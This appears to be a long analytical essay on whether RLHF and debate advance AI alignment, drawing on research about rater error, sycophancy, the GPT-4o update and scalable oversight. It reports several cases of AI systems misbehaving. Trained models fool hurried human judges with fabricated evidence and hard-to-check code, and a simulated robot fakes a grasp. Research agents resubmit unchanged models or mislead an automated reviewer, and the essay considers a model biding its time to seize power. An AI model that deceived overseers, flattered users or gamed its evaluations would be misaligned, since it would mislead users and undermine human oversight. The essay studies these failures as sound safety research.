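Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two ways an unaided overseer can fail. She may not know whether an action is good, and so be unable to give feedback that selects for good actions, or she may be wrong about it and give feedback that selects for AI systems that deceive her.

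Adding raters and taking the majority answer corrects random errors, but it does not help when raters are only guessing, and when they tend to make the same mistake, a large group is almost certain to choose the wrong answer. Suppose each rater independently chooses between a right and a wrong answer. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 68 percent of the time with five raters and 98 percent of the time with 101. If each is guessing, the majority is right half the time, however many raters vote. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 32 percent of the time with five raters and only 2 percent of the time with 101.

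Real raters' mistakes can be correlated, for instance through common misconceptions, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, and found that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about routine facts or standard greetings, so there may be no correct rating for such items. Random ratings of this kind average out, but the order in which a rater sees the replies can push many ratings in the same direction.

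Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, such as haste and carelessness, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. They consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot judge difficult work well and can be misled. They cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

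### The hand in front of the ball

In the best-known case of a misled judge, from the 2017 work on human feedback, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, with people judging video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

The raters saw a flat image, in which a hand around the ball and a hand in front of the ball look much the same. If two situations produce identical images, a reward model cannot learn to prefer one to the other from any number of comparisons between images. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth.

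The person who started the exchange on LessWrong thought this a very weak counterexample to RLHF, because anyone watching the published clip can see that the hand misses the ball. But the published clip includes the white lines. The example is weak in another respect, because someone noticed the mistake and knew what the raters needed to see. Casper and colleagues therefore class it as a tractable problem. It shows that training can exploit a gap in the raters' view without anyone intending it, but it is little evidence about tasks on which nobody knows what the raters would need to see.

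### Flattery in the preference data

Raters can also err because a language model tells them what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

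To find out whether human feedback had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these descriptions. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a reply.

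In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write replies that convincingly agreed with each. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the user's error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers reasoned that collecting more human feedback could improve the reward model if people preferred the truthful replies, so they showed the flattering replies and the full corrections to crowdworkers. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, without being able to look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so the raters shared some of the reward model's error.

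This test was severe because each flattering reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. In a related test, the researchers drew 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter and had different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were flattering, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model therefore often picked a flattering reply when a truthful one was available.

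Agreement is not always flattery, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to assess both the user's claim and the degree of agreement in the replies. They analysed three collections of human comparisons:

| | Chosen reply agreed more | Chosen reply agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
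| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the two replies agreed with the user equally. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the results depended on who was judging. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values, it was 2.3 points against agreement.

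These findings weaken the simple explanation that people like flattery and RLHF teaches models to flatter. They also support the WebGPT researcher's view that much depends on getting the right judgements from people.

A slight preference can still have a large effect under strong optimisation. Excluding ties, raters in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable reply 59 percent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. Suppose a policy starts equally likely to give an agreeable or a critical reply, and nothing else about the replies matters. The optimal policy then agrees 59 percent of the time with a KL penalty of β = 1, and 97 percent of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which a bias in preference data shifts a model's behaviour.

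The training effects that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured were much smaller. They trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were instructed to suppress those values. Flattery can also increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

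### A favourable test of a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, the company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Since the test also measured approval, it was likely to miss the same fault as the reward, and more thumbs-up data from the same users would not have exposed that fault.

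Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the model anyway because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. So people could spot the problem, though not by rating a single reply. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery the new reward caused.

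### Training that made the judges worse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared what people approved of with what was correct. It could do this because, unlike the GPT-4o episode, it used tasks for which correctness could be checked. In the first task, a model was given a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the second, it had to write a program that solved a given problem.

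The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of the programs to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This handwritten reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

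They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with programming experience. Each had three minutes for a question or ten for a program, and did not know whether the output came from before or after training. The correctness of the outputs barely improved, but people's verdicts changed:

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
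|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Verdicts that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The people who judged the model trained on the specific reward model were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. In Shlegeris's terms, they had gone from barely knowing to being mistaken.

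The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained model made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass tests that people wrote on the spot and the model had never seen. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

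Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward. These models gave correct answers more often, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was little better than chance on their own model.

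This is the strongest evidence here for Habryka's objection. What the policy learned from the reward model also misled people who had no part in its training, so it was not just exploiting quirks of the reward model. The study is limited in that its models were small by current standards and people had little time. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so careful judges could get these questions right. The result concerns hurried people on hard tasks, but companies collect much of their feedback under the same conditions.

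More recent models are better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and prepared for an average of eight hours. In conversation, they shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so this does not show that AI is better at defending falsehoods than truths. But it suggests that it is unsafe for a reward to depend on people's ability to resist a skilled arguer.

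### How debate is meant to help

Habryka named debate as a method that could count as progress. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), a year after Christiano and Amodei had helped to write the paper on the backflip. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive a question and give different answers.
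2. They take turns making short statements, in which each can support its own answer or attack the other's.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who won. The winner gets a reward and the loser a penalty.

A lone adviser, like the trained model in the reading task, gains from any falsehood the judge misses, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to point the falsehood out. Irving and his co-authors hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

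Their theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve when memory is limited in the same way but time is unlimited. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that some problems in PSPACE are much harder than any in P.

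A board game shows how a limited judge could settle such a problem. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves, counting both players' moves. If each position allows 30 moves, a full check would cover about 10⁵⁹ lines of play. In a debate, the side claiming that White can win plays White, and the other side plays Black. With perfect play on both sides, White wins within 40 moves if and only if the claim is true, so the judge has to check only the 40 moves played and the result.

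The same reasoning applies to every problem in PSPACE, provided that the debate can be long enough and both sides play perfectly. With a single adviser that offers a proof, the judge can check answers only to problems in the smaller class NP, such as puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of how a human judge could supervise models that solve problems in PSPACE should put learning at its centre, though it calls it "tempting" to conclude that such supervision is possible. The argument about perfect play describes where training ought to end, but doesn't show that training gets there. It also assumes that the judge never errs on the last small step. In the board game, that step is reading the rules, but a debate about medicine or economic policy may have no step so simple that everyone judges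 it correctly.

### What judges make of a debate

Experiments have therefore concentrated on the judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Khan and colleagues got a better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and quoted from it to support opposing answers. Both human and AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than without help. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy.

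Khan and colleagues drew their questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. Wen's judges got worse when a single model learned to persuade them, while Khan's got better when both sides of a debate became more persuasive. This is the best experimental reason to think that debate differs in kind from asking people what they approve of. But the studies also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mostly by selecting among possible arguments, not by reinforcement learning, and their judges could see which quotations were genuine.

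In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able, debate had mixed results against the judge alone. This second case is closer to the one that worries alignment researchers, because a person supervising a superhuman system may have all the information and still not understand it.

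The newest results on AI judges conflict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to assess. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker models did not. Yet *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges. The difference between people and models matters because a model has to stand in for people during a long training run, as the reward model does in RLHF. If that model does not learn from debates as people do, debate also has the problem of mispredicted judgements.

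*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give one side of a debate an advantage, including on questions with a known answer. It notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. If an opponent finds the flaw in 90 percent of wrong answers and the judge recognises it in 60 percent of those cases, 46 percent of the wrong answers survive. The study kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed an AI judge, so it is better evidence that such tricks can matter than of how often they would decide an ordinary debate.

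### Arguments that hide an error

Even a perfect judge may reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but has to point to a specific step. If she picks one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it undermines the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

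Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the problem in 2025 with a protocol called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, states how probable each step is, but does not have to find the error. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that step.

In the example, the estimator can give each step a 99 percent probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. The estimator can show this without locating the error. The prover can't locate the error either, so it can't easily show that any particular estimate is too low.

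If the estimator in this example had given each step a probability of 99.9 percent, the combined probability would have been about 90 percent, so a difference of less than one percentage point in each estimate decides whether the conclusion looks likely. The guarantee therefore holds only for arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences, and it is unclear how many real arguments qualify. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which develops another protocol, credits prover–estimator debate with progress on obfuscated arguments. The results for both protocols concern idealised debaters and do not settle how a trained model and a human judge would behave.

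### The gap in ability

These results don't show how far ahead of its judge a system can be before oversight fails. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and using Elo ratings. In an ordinary Elo contest, a player rated 200 points below the opponent can expect to score about 24 percent of the points, and one rated 400 points below about 9 percent.

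General ability does not fully determine whether the overseer or the system wins, since some tasks favour the overseer. The researchers estimated how a model's skill in each role grew with its general ability, using debate and three other games. Overseers did worse as the gap in general ability widened, though their performance fell less in debate than in the other games. They also considered a chain in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps make each act of supervision more reliable, but they require a longer chain, which has more places to fail.

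This is closer than the overoptimisation curves to the comparison that Ngo's crux requires, because it relates the success of oversight to the ability of the system being overseen. However, language models played both roles in simple games, and a model's rating in such a game may be a poor guide to how well a person would supervise alignment research.

### Whether debate is different in principle

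A debate ends in a human judgement that serves as a reward, as a comparison does in RLHF. If people find a falsehood more convincing than its refutation, debate rewards the falsehood too. Habryka's complaint that RLHF does not specify when to press the button applies equally to the judge of a debate. Casper and colleagues define RLHF by its usual three steps, and a system trained on debates with a learned judge would seem to go through all of them. Shlegeris also uses "RLHF" broadly, to include training with AI-assisted overseers. He considers training with unaided people the baseline plan of someone who hasn't really tried, and expects good plans to use the broader kind.

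Habryka could answer that debate specifies what the judge gets to see, which RLHF leaves open, although it does not tell her what to value. Debate also gives a capable system an incentive to look for mistakes she would miss. There is an argument, which relies on strong assumptions, that her verdicts can then be right on questions far beyond her own ability, and no such argument exists for asking unaided people which output they like.

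This is a reasonable distinction, but it changes his position. The white lines in the robot's video and WebGPT's citations also showed raters things they would have missed. If improving what the judge sees counts as progress, then some of the work done under the name of RLHF was progress too, and the remaining question is how much it helped, which is what Ngo had proposed to ask.

Habryka needs a stricter standard to exclude those aids but still count debate as an advance. Under that standard, a method advances outer alignment only if there is a general reason to expect its judgements to stay correct as systems become more capable than their judges. Citations fail this test because a model can cite misleadingly, and RLHF with unaided raters clearly fails it. Debate passes only to the extent that its assumptions about judges and hidden errors hold. This standard is principled, but it differs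 from the premise his original argument needed. That premise was that a method cannot advance outer alignment at all if it leaves open what to reward, which would exclude debate too.

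## Other measures of progress: cost, usefulness and fitness for a purpose

Few people who credit RLHF with progress claim that it would stay reliable with systems far more capable than their judges. Christiano, who does credit it, warns against loosely equating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. He values it mainly because harder methods build on it. Others point to the human labour it saves, or ask whether it is good enough for a particular job. Habryka wants to count against RLHF whatever the work did to speed up AI in general. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

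### The cost of supervision

One measure of progress is whether a method gets the same behaviour from fewer labels, hours or dollars. RLHF does well on this measure, since the 2017 system needed human judgements on less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

Shlegeris grants that this matters. He would much prefer a future in which aligning a model takes thousands of labels and critiques from a team of the best labellers to one in which it takes millions. Needing fewer labels can also make the labels better, because labellers have more time for each one. If a developer can pay for 5,000 hours of judging, a method that needs 600,000 comparisons leaves 30 seconds for each, while one that needs 30,000 leaves ten minutes, which is what WebGPT's contractors took on average.

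But Shlegeris says that cheaper RLHF doesn't solve two problems. The first is oversight, because extra minutes don't help a judge with a question they couldn't answer in a year. He calls the second the catastrophe problem. Even if every judgement were correct, a model might behave well while it waited for a chance to seize power, and feedback on its earlier behaviour would not expose it. He also worries that cheaper RLHF could bring powerful AI sooner. He thinks research on making RLHF cheaper probably helps alignment a little, but he doesn't normally recommend it to researchers or funders.

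Label counts are also hard to compare across models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought its score in an automated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, from 2023, used over 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly 600 times as many. But the early version of Opus had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, the new examples came from simple templates and public datasets, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure. Much of the difference in numbers may come from a better starting point, and nobody has shown that the early Opus and Llama 2-Chat ended up behaving equally well.

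### What later methods needed

Christiano values RLHF as a prerequisite for the methods proposed to remedy its flaws. Those methods, such as debate, also train a system on judgements that are expensive to collect, so someone had to get the basic version working first. He also argues that most researchers are unmoved by a fix for a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, but can look for the flaw once the method exists. He mentions models that mislead their overseers as a failure that RLHF makes easier to study. Wen and colleagues later studied this failure when they trained models and found that judges short of time wrongly approved of their output.

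Shlegeris accepts most of this but objects to calling RLHF an alignment technique. He thinks good alignment plans will very probably use RLHF in the broad sense. But they will probably also use backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each number in a neural network should change to reduce its error, and he wouldn't call that an alignment technique. Someone who wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible, without caring whether it was aligned, would plausibly want RLHF too.

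His comparison shows that the standard is too broad, since debate between AI systems also requires computer chips. RLHF is a more specific requirement than chips or backpropagation. A program that labels photographs doesn't need it, but a system trained on a human judge's verdicts needs some way to learn from them. Even so, one participant in the forum discussions argued that AI companies need RLHF for their products anyway, so safety researchers should leave it to them and work on the problems it won't solve.

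Research on debate also depends less on RLHF than Christiano's argument suggests. Khan and colleagues improved their debaters mostly by selecting among possible arguments, and still found that debate helped judges. RLHF is more nearly necessary for training systems by debate than for testing whether debate helps a judge.

### What RLHF did for ChatGPT

Habryka objects that the work also hastened dangerous capabilities. He judges a method by how much it helps safety minus how much it hastens those capabilities.

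In early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved credit for most of its success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated the effect to be on the order of $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano disagreed about the cause. OpenAI had already released two related models, text-davinci-002, which it tuned by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which it tuned with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have done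 nearly as well, and that the public would have noticed the improvement anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, then seemed to offer a test. It behaved aggressively towards users, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a commercially unviable product. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that even text-davinci-002 did not. Gwern added that average quality on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a model behaves with hostile users, which is what a large company worries about. That is a fair criticism of the comparisons Christiano relied on, but the test depends on Gwern's guess about Microsoft's methods. The experiments on summaries slightly support Habryka's view, since training on feedback beat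 imitation, though perhaps partly because of better data.

The dispute about money shrank once Habryka and Christiano defined their terms. Habryka estimated total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI. He was even more worried about the number of companies joining the race. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models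 between 2017 and 2020 at perhaps a few days.

The two men's estimates for ChatGPT differed by about a factor of four or more, and the disagreement can't be settled because nobody can observe what 2023 would have been like without the product. One man was defending his own work, and the other had argued against it for years.

A deeper objection to the subtraction is that it penalises success. A chatbot that doesn't abuse its users is easier to sell because it is better behaved. If debate ever makes AI advice trustworthy, companies will sell that as well, and Habryka's standard will count this against debate. Christiano compares holding back such improvements to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them. He also thinks restraint would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

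### Benchmarks that track capability

Investment is only one way to measure the capability side of the account. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the tests that researchers use for safety measure anything besides general ability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many language models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. Reduce each model's scores to one capability score, using the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this single number captured about 71 percent of the variation.
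3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how far the two rankings agree.

They used Spearman's correlation for the last step. It is 100 percent if two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 100 to 90. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
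|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a prompt designed to get round the refusal | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
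| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and several safety benchmarks correlated with them as strongly. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

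MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what people prefer, which is what RLHF trains for, but a model can also rise on either by becoming more capable. Even among base models, which have had no chat training, MT-Bench scores had a 64.2 percent correlation with capability. A high place in Chatbot Arena is therefore weak evidence that RLHF has made a model safer.

RLHF may still add something besides capability, because Ren and colleagues compared different models with one another, whereas the effect of RLHF is the difference between one model before and after training. They make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. It follows accuracy almost perfectly across many language models (95.5 percent), but it can still show whether a technique has improved the probabilities of a single model. The same reasoning supports the debate experiments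 by Khan and colleagues, which used QuALITY to compare judges with and without a debate. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

They advise working on the problems that larger models won't fix and leaving the rest alone. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a method that reduced it would count as net progress. The GPT-4o episode suggests that RLHF, as companies have practised it, can make sycophancy worse.

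Later work makes the subtraction harder to carry out. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and classifies each as safe or unsafe. The link with capability depended on how the answers were scored. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models, which shows that correlations based on few models can be unreliable.

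R-Judge's official score has a stranger defect. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that calls everything unsafe catches them all, and since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, it scores

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although the program can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one. Subtracting the part of such a score that is due to capability would not give a measure of safety.

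*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks said to test the same capability rank models in similar orders, but benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagree and sometimes reverse each other's rankings. A concept such as bias may have several independent parts, so the paper doesn't attribute the disagreement to poorly built benchmarks. Whatever the cause, there is no single measure of safety with which to judge progress beyond gains in capability.

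It also matters whether safety improves or worsens as capability increases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several independent benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own initiative. This fits the negative correlations Ren and colleagues found, so a method that only kept these problems from getting worse as models grew would still be some progress.

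### Automating alignment research

Ngo proposed a more concrete test, whether rewards can withstand the optimisation needed to automate most alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar threshold, AI that safely does such research at least as well as top human experts. People with such AI could do at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, which could then help to automate the rest.

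To test the checkable part, Chen and colleagues set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

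A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A model that goes from 60 percent to 70 percent closes a quarter of its gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

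For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23 percent of the gap in one run and 29 percent in another.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to each spend up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 somewhat noisy scores. In a second comparison that avoids this problem,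 agents that started from a human's idea and were free to develop it did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Preference training contributed to the result. About 95 percent of the methods for power seeking used it, mostly as DPO. But the agents generally built their training examples from the small model's own outputs and from labels that a program assigned, so the result supports the usefulness of training methods that grew out of RLHF but provides little evidence about human feedback itself.

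Ngo's threshold was *most* alignment research, and the work of Chen and colleagues has serious limits when judged against it. They chose failures that already had public benchmarks and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark to optimise against, and that failures which appear only over days of work would allow far fewer attempts. Some agents also cheated, and the researchers caught this in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, while in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. No cheating method was among those reported, but these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

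The remaining research may be the difficult part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automation could badly mislead people even if no agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. Alignment research has to end in a judgement about whether the next system is safe to deploy. Nobody can test that directly by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, so someone has to decide what indirect tests show and how to combine the results.

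Combining the conclusions of several papers is difficult because their errors may not be independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. That chance rises to 30 percent if all ten rest on the same assumption and it has a 30 percent chance of being false. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, some of which will be hard for a human reader to spot.

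Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate in its present form solves the problem. Some of the smaller questions in a debate would still need judgements on which experts disagree, and existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

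The two papers are compatible, and Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for starting with failures that benchmarks can measure. Together they suggest that AI can already do a useful part of alignment research, but that nobody knows how to check whether it does the rest well. A reader's comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that the imbalance may be permanent, because capability research can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. A comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment* rates getting good alignment research out of early AI systems as only about as important as doing the research directly.

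If RLHF is judged by its fitness for this purpose, it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. The agents could do the work mainly because language models had become much more capable, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much human feedback helped to make the agents follow instructions honestly most of the time. Judging it this way also means assuming that automating alignment research is a good plan. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about the risks, a method could be fit for that purpose and still lead people to trust a dangerous system.

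### Standards for the worst case

That risk is the best argument for the strict standard, under which the case for a method must still hold when a system is more capable than its judges. This standard would let Habryka count debate as an advance, but not RLHF.

Bowkis and colleagues supply most of the case that alignment methods must be judged partly by argument if experiments on weak systems can't settle whether they work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Experiments and Einstein's theory eventually corrected them, and the mistake did no lasting harm. A mistaken belief that an AI system is safe, however, could lead people to deploy it before anyone finds the error, and they might not get a second attempt. Researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than people, and a method that works on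 those may fail on stronger ones.

RLHF with unaided judges fails this standard, and debate meets it only if its assumptions hold. Verifiable rewards meet it only where the check covers everything that matters, as the rules of Go do for a game of Go. A method can also meet the standard in theory because its inventors made assumptions that remove the difficulty.

Debate also addresses only half of the problem Shlegeris describes. It might help a judge recognise a bad answer, but it would not expose a system that gave good answers until it could take power. If the standard is applied strictly, none of the three methods meets it.

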